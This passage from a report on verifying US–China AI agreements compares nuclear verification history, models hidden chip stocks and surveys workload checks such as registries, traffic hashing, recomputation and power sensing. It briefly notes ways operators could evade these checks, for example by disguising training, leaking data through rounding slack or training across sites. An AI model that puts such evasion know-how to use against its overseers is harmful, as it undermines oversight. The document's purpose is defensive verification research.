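Researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 with arrangements of metal blocks. No treaty uses this or any other method of authenticating warheads. Arms treaties have instead limited missiles and launchers, or counted each covered object on a missile as a warhead. Nearly 60 years of intermittent work have produced promising equipment that no pair of rivals has accepted.

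### How far the cases support the optimists

| Problem | Years of work | Technical result | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting underground tests | About 10 to reach the 1963 target, 38 to the 1996 treaty | Better than the early negotiators had asked for | Left out of the 1963 treaty; the 1996 ban is not in force |
| Measuring tests against the 150-kiloton limit | 14, from the treaty to the joint experiment | Direct measurement at each other's sites | In force since 1990 |
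| Intermediate-range missiles | About 6 years of negotiation | Mostly existing methods, with a few new devices | Inspections for 13 years; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Biological weapons | 10, from VEREX to the collapse | A list of partly useful measures | No protocol |
| Authenticating warheads | Nearly 60, on and off | Prototypes and a demonstrated principle | No treaty uses them |

The first three cases favour the view that serious work finds verification methods, but they are a biased sample, because the treaties that states signed are the ones people remember and historians study. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to measure how intensive verification is across arms control agreements. Any such comparison tends to miss the limits that governments never proposed because nobody could see how to check them.

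Research money also followed political demand. The United States funded Vela because test-ban talks were under way and it wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. It might have spent less on a problem that looked hopeless or that no negotiator had raised. This bias can also make failures look worse than they are. Since no treaty has required anyone to authenticate a warhead, no government has had a strong reason to finish developing the equipment for it.

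Of the five problems, only underground testing received a large, well-funded scientific effort with plenty of real data, and that effort succeeded. This is encouraging for AI, but it is only one case.

But good methods did not bring agreement quickly. Seismology was good enough by the late 1960s, yet the comprehensive test ban came in 1996. Panda and McKeon's view that politics was the main obstacle fits this record better than the Center for Humane Technology's claim that nuclear restraint came about largely because of technology. Their view also fits the February 2026 expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the expiry to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up, not to a lack of verification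 methods.

Technical doubt still did some harm of its own, because in 1963 it gave opponents of a comprehensive nuclear test ban a respectable argument based on wrong estimates. With ten more years of seismology, Kennedy could have made a stronger case to the Senate.

### What carries over to AI

Panda and McKeon note that arms control between states, unlike the IAEA's safeguards, has no standard form. The INF Treaty relied on very intrusive inspections, whereas the test ban's monitoring network works entirely from a distance. Two governments limiting AI would likewise have to design checks for the particular rule they had agreed on. Some writers on AI start from the IAEA's safeguards instead. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, for example, goes through them mechanism by mechanism.

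As with the test ban, the verifier of an AI agreement has to pick out a few forbidden events from many innocent ones that look similar, and a signal that nobody has thought to examine might separate them. Engineers studying AI workloads are much better placed than the seismologists of 1958, who had a single explosion to learn from. The engineers can run thousands of training jobs on their own chips, including jobs disguised as something else, without a rival's permission.

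Seismic waves from nuclear tests cross borders, so the United States could improve its monitoring for decades while the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in. A computation produces no comparable signal outside the data centre, so most methods for checking workloads need the other side's consent before they can be used in its data centres.

The physics of earthquakes also does not change in response to detection methods, so what seismologists learned in 1965 is still true. The INF Treaty had a similar advantage, since a missile's diameter is hard to alter and a new missile takes years to develop. A method for recognising AI training, however, could stop working when developers change how they train.

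Warhead inspection, the closest precedent for AI verification, may also be the least encouraging. Inspectors in both cases want to confirm a single fact about something the owner must keep secret, and they depend on equipment that either side might have rigged. AI has one advantage because cryptography can prove a result about private data without revealing the data, as Lawfare notes. Cryptography can't do this for plutonium, which has to be measured with physical instruments. But the proof still has to cover the right data, and somebody must have recorded those data honestly.

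Companies own most of the leading AI data centres, and they might object to inspections for the same commercial reasons that the United States gave in the biological weapons talks in 2001.

The 1959 and 1988 meetings also suggest that the two sides should do the research together. In 1959 each delegation arrived with its own interpretation of data from a few American explosions, and the scientists disagreed along national lines. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends working towards verification research that both countries trust. The nearest equivalent to the 1988 experiment would be a joint trial on a data centre whose workload both sides already know, and it could begin before either government had agreed to any limits.

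## Whether hidden computing power could be kept small enough

The test ban's monitoring network misses very small nuclear tests, but a very small test gives a cheat only a small advantage. Inspectors counting AI chips will miss some too. How much that matters depends on how the compute a state could keep hidden compares with the compute it would need for the dangerous result that the agreement forbids. A state gains little if it can hide much less than it needs, but once it can hide as much as it needs, it can do all the forbidden work in secret, even if checks on declared data centres are perfect.

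### A worked example

Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, a state hides 1.5 per cent of them, and a forbidden training run needs 1 million. The state would have 150,000 hidden chips, or 15 per cent of what the run needs.

That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about 333,000 after one year and 111,000 after two. The hidden stock will be large enough after about 1.7 years. A state that hid 5 per cent, or 500,000 chips, would have enough after about 0.6 years.

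In general, if H is the number of hidden chips, N the number needed today, and g the factor by which the need falls each year, the hidden stock suffices after log(N/H) / log(g) years. An agreement that restricted AI research might reduce g, with these results:

| The need falls each year by a factor of | Years until 1.5% hidden is enough | Years until 5% hidden is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
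| 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

Good chip accounting gains more time when research is slow. Cutting the hidden share of chips from 5 to 1.5 per cent gains about 1.1 years if the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, but more than six years if it falls by a factor of 1.2.

The example is too favourable to the verifier, because a patient state could run fewer chips for longer. If 1 million chips would finish the run in three months, 150,000 would finish it in 20 months, even with no improvement in algorithms. With those 150,000 chips, the state could finish soonest, in about 18 months, by waiting about seven months for better algorithms and then training for eleven. With 500,000 chips, it would start at once and finish in six months.

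### What each part of the chip count can miss

A verifier must account for 98.5 per cent of all chips to keep the hidden share down to 1.5 per cent. Inspectors with full access to the few factories that make advanced chips could count almost every new chip.

Past production is harder to verify. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank the Institute for Progress, reports that TSMC made more than 3 million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Chinese firms' AI work, sometimes in breach of US rules. Huawei also stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect. A count of finished chips would miss parts like these, which their owner could assemble later. Chip factories can also be wrong about who their customers are. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that shell companies had got round their checks.

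Outsiders can estimate only roughly how many chips have already been sold. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue, estimates how much came from each chip model, and divides by estimated prices. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 3 million chips from the newer Blackwell generation.

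In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips by the computing power of an H100. It had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the category for other owners. This one error was about 5 per cent of the total, more than three times the hidden share in the first example. A verifier with the manufacturers' serial numbers should be able to count chips much more accurately.

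A registry would use those serial numbers to record who owns each chip and where it is. A state could still hide chips that were sold before the registry opened or later removed from it. If 3 per cent of 10 million chips break each year, owners will remove 300,000 from the registry annually, twice the smaller hidden stock in the example. A state could report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would have to see the chips being removed.

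The registry would also need to record how powerful each chip is. According to Epoch AI, in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it builds with Google, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Losing track of 100,000 of these TPUs would be as serious as losing track of 250,000 H100s.

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared data centre almost exactly, but not those at a site they don't know about. Location checks might reveal that some chips have left the declared sites. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that owners outside the United States should have to prove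 periodically that their chips are not in China before they could import more.

An AI treaty would need finer detail than that, because China would be allowed to own many chips and the verifier would want to know which building each was in. A chip that stops responding may also be broken, switched off or stolen. The verifier can therefore use location checks to find out which chips are missing, but not where they went.

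Satellite images and electricity records are best at revealing large sites. The most powerful known AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. At the same rate, 150,000 hidden chips in one place would draw about 225 megawatts and be hard to hide. If they were spread over 100 sites, each site would draw a little over 2 megawatts, as a factory might.

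Estimates based only on outside information are much too coarse to detect a hidden stock of this size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range spans 15 per cent of the world total, so China could have 300,000 hidden chips, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, and still fall well within it. IFP has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute, which might narrow the range.

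### What smuggling has shown about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling has shown how easily chips can disappear after a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to count nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, was 660,000, about a third of all China's compute, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

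Epoch AI's range is about 1.5 to 8 per cent of a world stock of 20 million, with a median of 3.3 per cent. The documented cases make up less than half of the median.

The smugglers' methods show why sales records are inadequate. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips. In the first, Chinese universities acquired the chips. In the second, traders shipped them through Southeast Asia. The third involved the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. On each route, the first buyer in the manufacturer's records may not be the final user.

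Fortune (2026) describes court records from a chip diversion case in which one of the accused was looking for people who could find buyers or act as a front company. An associate allegedly replied, telling them to delete every reference to China because it would attract the US government's attention. Screenshots of the exchange ended up in court. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct a diversion like this from the people involved, but by then the chips may already be in use.

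American authorities have also hidden location trackers in AI chip shipments, but only in selected shipments already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A treaty would need closer to complete coverage.

The smuggling figures measure how well American officials can follow chips into a country that does not help them, so they do not predict how many chips a state could hide under a treaty. Many of the smuggled chips probably sit in ordinary Chinese data centres, where treaty inspectors could count them. But the known smugglers were largely private traders, and a government breaking a treaty could supply false customs papers and put the chips on military bases.

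### The hidden stock in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario known as Plan A, contains one of the most detailed estimates of the stock of hidden computing power under a specific agreement. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit.

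Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the plan's team expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the manufacturers' customer records should lead to the others.

The plan's supplement on covert projects, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and the American search are competent. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of the 200 million forecast for the start of 2029.

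These percentages refer to the world's compute, while Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5 per cent to China's chips alone. If China still has about 14 per cent of the world's compute in 2029, as ChinaTalk's figures imply it does today, 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would be a tenth of China's, and the Americans would have found only 90 per cent of the chips in China. The number of hidden chips would be the same, but American senators might find this percentage much less reassuring.

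Alexander reports that a hidden project of this kind would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and gain a decisive advantage. The formula above gives some idea of what this time depends on. Suppose the project had 1.5 million H100-equivalents and needed 100 million, roughly the amount used for AI research in 2029 in the scenario. If the amount needed fell threefold a year, the project would have enough in less than four years. For this to take at least ten years, the amount needed could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.5 a year. The plan uses a more detailed model, but its estimate of a decade depends on slowing research as well as finding chips.

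The estimate is a forecast, and no government has yet searched for another's AI chips on this scale. It still gives governments a reason to begin a registry before they have an agreement, since the cheating it describes would start a year before the agreement.

### How quickly the need could fall

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate of past algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 by how well they predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. In other words, it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At these rates, a hidden stock of 150,000 chips in the first example would be enough after 1.8 years, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

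The compute needed for a dangerous ability could fall faster or slower than the compute needed to predict text, and it might fall a very long way. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* points out that a human brain may do the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. Estimates for the brain differ by factors of hundreds, but if this one is right, 20 years of a brain's activity comes to about 6 × 10^23 calculations, less than developers used to train many models in 2025. Nobody knows how to train an AI that efficiently. The comparison suggests only that it is physically possible for the compute needed to fall within the capacity of a state's hidden chips.

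Training across many sites makes hidden chips more useful. Chips normally exchange data constantly during training, which favours putting them all in one building. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that reduced the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites occasionally combine their results. If training once needed a connection of 1,000 gigabits a second, it would now need about 10, which is commercially available.

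The published tests used models with at most a few billion weights, so they do not show that developers could train the largest models this way. But a verifier can't safely rule this out, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that it was possible. Some loss of efficiency would not help the verifier much. If spreading the work over 100 sites wasted a third of the compute, 150,000 hidden chips would do the work of 100,000. Because the compute needed falls threefold a year, that loss would delay the state by only about four and a half months.

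### Tighter thresholds

One possible response is to set an agreement's limits far below the level that seems dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI report, proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This proposal, which also sets a 16-H100 limit on unmonitored clusters, is the strictest of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

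At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10^24. An owner who stayed just below the cluster limit could therefore do some training without the required approval, but could hardly complete a prohibited run on that cluster.

A larger hidden cluster of about 320 H100s would exceed the cap in three months, and no count of the world's chips will find every group of that size. But a state that secretly went slightly over the cap would gain little from breaking the agreement, because its model would be of roughly the same class as models that anyone could download in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The low cap leaves a wide gap between the smallest violation and a dangerous one, and the verifier has to catch a cheat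 within that gap.

The gap will narrow if algorithms keep improving. If their efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would be as effective as one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The draft agreement lets its members change the thresholds, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective.

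Lowering the threshold cannot solve the problem of hidden computing power forever. Astral Codex Ten predicts that once university-sized computers can train a dangerous AI, agreements between rivals will no longer work without trust, because anyone could hide a few such computers.

### Limits on research

The draft by Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on algorithms that brings superintelligence closer, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The second ban would presumably cover better ways of training across many sites. The draft would enforce both bans partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because a few people with a good idea can do this research without a data centre.

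The more compute such research takes, the more a verifier could slow it. If most useful discoveries come from large experiments, or only work in large models, the monitoring of chips will also slow research. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that the plan does too little to stop them. This critic would restrict what researchers may publish and station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories.

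According to a reply in the same discussion, that remedy would not keep an extremely efficient algorithm from the two governments whose agreement needs verifying. If both have people in the laboratories, both will learn of any such algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Restricting publication would still keep it from terrorists and smaller states.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes all AI research public. Because a covert project can then copy new algorithms, the plan limits algorithmic progress and lets monitored AI improve mainly through more chips, which a covert project would have to obtain for itself.

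### Ageing chips

Hidden chips wear out, and the state may find replacements hard to get, but this helps the verifier much only when research is already slow. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, the state in the first example, where the computing power needed falls threefold a year, must wait 1.9 years instead of 1.7. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of just 1.2 a year, the state must wait 25 years instead of about 10.

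Chips can also become outdated while they still work. IFP found that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train leading models for about four years. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. A state could therefore expect a hidden stock to stay useful for several years.

Whether it matters that hidden chips become outdated depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is a model that could escape human control, an old chip is as dangerous as it was when it was hidden. If the danger is that one state will overpower another, the hidden chips matter less as the monitored stock grows. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the monitored stock kept growing at that rate, a hidden stock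 that began at 1.5 per cent of the total would fall to about 0.1 per cent after three years.

This works only if new chips don't go missing as well. If factories made 10 million new chips in the first year and 1 per cent went missing, a hidden stock of 150,000 would grow to 250,000.

*Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism of growth in monitored compute. He calls the additional compute "dry tinder" because governments could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement broke down. Restricting the supply of chips would avoid this build-up, but with fewer chips in the world, a hidden stock of 100,000 would give its owner a larger advantage.

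## Whether inspectors could tell what known chips are doing

Inspectors who had counted every chip in a declared data centre would still need special equipment to learn whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Several teams have started to design and test this equipment.

The equipment would have to check claims such as "this data centre runs only an approved model". One of the most detailed plans for doing this is *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. It relies mainly on records of the data entering and leaving the machines. In a forerunner that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier would rerun parts of the training to check them.

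### From declaration to verdict

The operator first registers the approved model by giving the verifier its hash, a short string of characters that a public formula produces from a file. The string is the same length however large the file is. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to find another file that gives the same string. The verifier can therefore recognise the approved model later without having seen it.

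While the data centre is running, network taps on its outside connections hash everything that goes in or out, such as customers' questions and the model's answers. The taps send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data, along with a manifest describing what each stretch of traffic contained. Once the verifier has the hashes, the operator can't alter the stored data unnoticed.

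The taps process the operator's secret data on the verifier's behalf, so the operator must be sure they send out only hashes. Glass splitters give the operator a copy of everything the taps send, and the operator compares this copy with hashes it calculates from its own data. The operator's equipment then retransmits the hashes with new timing, so that the taps can't leak data through small delays. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

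Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data that were hashed. The data go into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room might hold as few as three racks of servers, and the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer system for it. Each system confirms that the data match the hashes, loads the approved model, feeds it the recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides see it. If the operator had secretly used a different model, the answers would normally differ.

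Someone might have rigged the fast AI chips that do the rerun. Cankaya would therefore withhold the recorded answer from those chips and compare it with their output on a much simpler device, which is easier to secure.

### Why two honest runs can differ

The comparison is harder because a model can give different outputs for the same input. AI chips round their results as they go, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. On a calculator that keeps only three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the way they split them depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests they are handling together.

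*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of software that turns text into lists of numbers, found that changing how many texts the software processed together changed the results by about one ten-millionth in 32-bit arithmetic and about one ten-thousandth in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic. Repeated runs under the same conditions were identical. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so even a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

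*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a statistical test. The verifier runs the approved model over the recorded answer instead of generating a new one, using the declared settings and the same random numbers. It measures how far the recorded tokens depart from those the model should have chosen, then judges whether harmless rounding could explain the gap.

The verifier has to choose how large a gap to tolerate, because a strict limit will lead it to accuse honest operators and a lenient one makes cheating easier. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an April 2026 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites tests on a model with 30 billion weights in which the check wrongly flagged honest output one time in 10,000. At that rate, a verifier running a million checks a day would get about 100 false alarms daily.

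Even at that setting, the variation the check allows could hide about 0.1 bits per token. The paper calculates that a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity might leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, but it matters because the taps do not stop secret work inside the building and are there to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results.

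Verifiers may not need to forgive anything. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gave results identical to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip;
- the model's weights;
- the versions of the software;
- the way the work was divided among chips;
- the number of requests processed together.

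Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one whole number per step of the calculation. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, including the H100. A verifier could use it to check a result without having or trusting one of those chips.

Some compressed models were exceptions. They used routines in which the order of the additions depended on split-second timing, so repeated runs gave different results. An operator would have to avoid such routines. The program that imitates the chips is also slow, and Cankaya tested it on a small model with 4 billion weights. The experiments covered only inference, not training.

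### How many records to check

A verifier can check a data centre's work by rerunning a random sample of it, because it needs to catch only one violation. Rerunning all of it would require a second data centre as big as the first.

Suppose 300 records contain violations and the verifier samples 1 per cent of all records. The sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing any given violation. The chance that it misses all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one. If the cheating continues at the same rate for a second period, the chance of missing every violation in both periods is about 0.24 per cent.

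The verifier must also recognise a violation when it examines one. If s is the share of records checked, r the chance of recognising a violation, and V the number of separate violations, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − sr)^V. With 1 per cent of records checked, the results are:

| Separate violations | Always recognised | Recognised half the time | Recognised one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
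| 30 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Doubling the chance of recognising a violation helps as much as doubling the number of checks. The violations must also be in separate records, because if all 300 were in one record, the verifier would have a 1 per cent chance of examining it.

*A system overview* also calculates what share of the records could be false if every random check comes back clean. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the records are false. After 3,000, that limit falls to 0.1 per cent. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre, so checking a huge site need not take more work than checking a small one.

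But 1 per cent of the work at a bigger site is more computing. If every record represents the same amount of work, 1 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips is the work of 1,000 chips, and 1 per cent across a country's 3 million chips is the work of 30,000. A verifier who wants to keep secret work below a fixed amount must therefore make more checks as the number of chips grows.

Because a few hundred checks can be enough, the verifier might eventually replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic technique that inspired the warhead test. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, three chips could prove about 300 passes a day. But the leading models are much larger, and researchers have not yet made such proofs reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

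### Work that leaves no record

An operator could answer every customer with the approved model and use the chips' spare capacity for something else. Checking a sample of the answers would not reveal this. The verifier therefore also has to add up the declared work and compare it with how much the chips could have done.

For example, 10,000 chips supply 240,000 chip-hours in a day. Suppose reruns show that the declared answers needed 190,000 chip-hours, and the operator reports another 40,000 as idle time or maintenance. That leaves 10,000 chip-hours unexplained, about 4 per cent of the total. The verifier would also want evidence that the chips reported as idle were idle.

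Exact reruns would help with this accounting because they confirm how many requests the chips processed together, and so how busy they were. Cankaya suggests another check, in which the verifier fills unused memory with random data and then demands randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A server can fetch data from its working memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but even a very fast disk takes several microseconds. If the operator had moved the random data to disk to make room for a secret job, the replies would arrive late.

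Filling the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, so the verifier could not do it constantly. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

### Signatures from inside the chip

Security features inside the chips could check the claim more directly. A chip with these features can hash the software and model that the operator loads, then sign the result with a secret key stored in the chip. The verifier compares this attestation with the hash of the approved model. Some chips already do a version of this as part of confidential computing. If everything works as intended, the verifier can tell which model the chip loaded without a sealed room or reruns.

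The verifier must then trust that the chip's maker hid no functions in the design, that nobody copied the key at the factory, and that the owner, who has the chip in its own building, has not extracted the key since.

According to Baker and colleagues, engineers would first have to find ways to confirm that a manufactured chip matches its published design and to establish what a program does when its author has tried to disguise it. They would also need thoroughly vetted security designs that anyone can examine, and manufacturers would have to build these into their leading chips.

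| | Security features in chips | Taps and recomputation | Power sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The verifier must trust** | The chip's maker, and the chip's defences against its owner | Its own devices, and the guards and seals around the site | Its own sensors, and the recordings it compares them with |
| **The operator must trust** | That the chip does not leak data | Its own devices, the splitters, and the sealing of the room | That the readings reveal few secrets |
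| **Existing chips** | Only those made with the features | Yes | Yes |
| **New hardware** | Better-protected chips | Taps and rerun computers, with faster taps for some training | Many sensors, and a reliable way to read clock speed |

### What power use reveals

An operator controls the software on its chips, but a sensor clamped round a chip's power cable works independently of that software. Three studies from 2026 tested whether electrical and similar readings can reveal hidden training in a data centre that is claimed to run only an approved model.

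Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI, then trained a program to sort the recordings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used chips' own readings, which are easier to collect but also easier to falsify. Both teams taught a program to recognize AI training and then tried to disguise the training.

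*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so the verifier does not have to guess how an operator might cheat.

| Study | Readings | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one H200 | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
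| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 98% sorted correctly | 43% caught |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one H200, for 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |

Kimpson also ran the check continuously, as a treaty verifier might. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced one every 8.8 hours, the verifier would get about 11,000 an hour. To reduce that number, the verifier would need to combine readings from many chips or set a stricter rule for raising an alarm.

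The model in these tests had only 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The check also depends on clean recordings of permitted work. If a recording omits some permitted work, the detector raises constant false alarms, which at least reveal the fault, but if someone has contaminated the recording, the detector may miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

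Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy an A100 chip used per calculation varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. The same meter reading could therefore correspond to very different amounts of work.

They calculated the most hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out, assuming the verifier also knew the number format of the declared work. The result was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in that format, which is possible because chips work faster in simpler formats. In their trials, cheating runs used as much energy as honest ones while doing hidden work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit lies between these figures, so a power meter alone is of little use for the capacity check.

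The upper figure falls to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed. But no reliable method of reading the clock speed from outside is ready to use, and without the clock speed the figure stays at around 1. Further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the state of the chip bring the figure down to 0.059. If that figure held across a site with 100,000 chips, an operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips. However, the team measured only single A100s, using the chips' own energy counters, and did not work out a limit for a whole site.

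These results are compatible with Kimpson's near-perfect detection, because Kimpson's detector looks for changes in the current's moment-to-moment pattern, whereas the capacity estimate uses only the total energy. Power sensors therefore look more promising for detecting unexpected kinds of work than for measuring how much work a chip has done.

### Prototypes and their tests

No team has yet shown that a complete system can withstand attack by skilled opponents. Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200 chips will use the DiFR test for its recomputation. The firm is working separately on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. Amodo's announcement describes the pilot's design but gives no results.

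*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes a gateway that would hash the traffic of a site with more than 100,000 chips and remove hidden signals from its timing and addressing. The designers have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so reaching it looks achievable. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They have not yet tested the hardware or had a red team attack it.

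Lucid Computing's testbed is the one that already has a red team. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, it consists of two servers with eight H100s each, inside a research institute that runs real workloads. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded. It compares signed statements from the chips with power readings, network measurements and the operator's manifest, so a cheat who forged one would also have to make it agree with the others.

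Lucid's system does not keep copies of all the traffic, which makes it less intrusive than Cankaya's plan but leaves less evidence for later reruns. The company intends to add recomputation.

The project is due to run for 18 months. Lucid aims to estimate computing work from power use to within 10 per cent, detect when someone moves the chips without permission, and fix every serious security flaw that the red team finds. An error of 10 per cent would be tolerable for 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 it would equal the work of 10,000. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of scaling up, and says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

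In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid offers outside researchers free space to test their own equipment in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. Lucid does not guarantee that AI chips will be available there.

### The open technical problems

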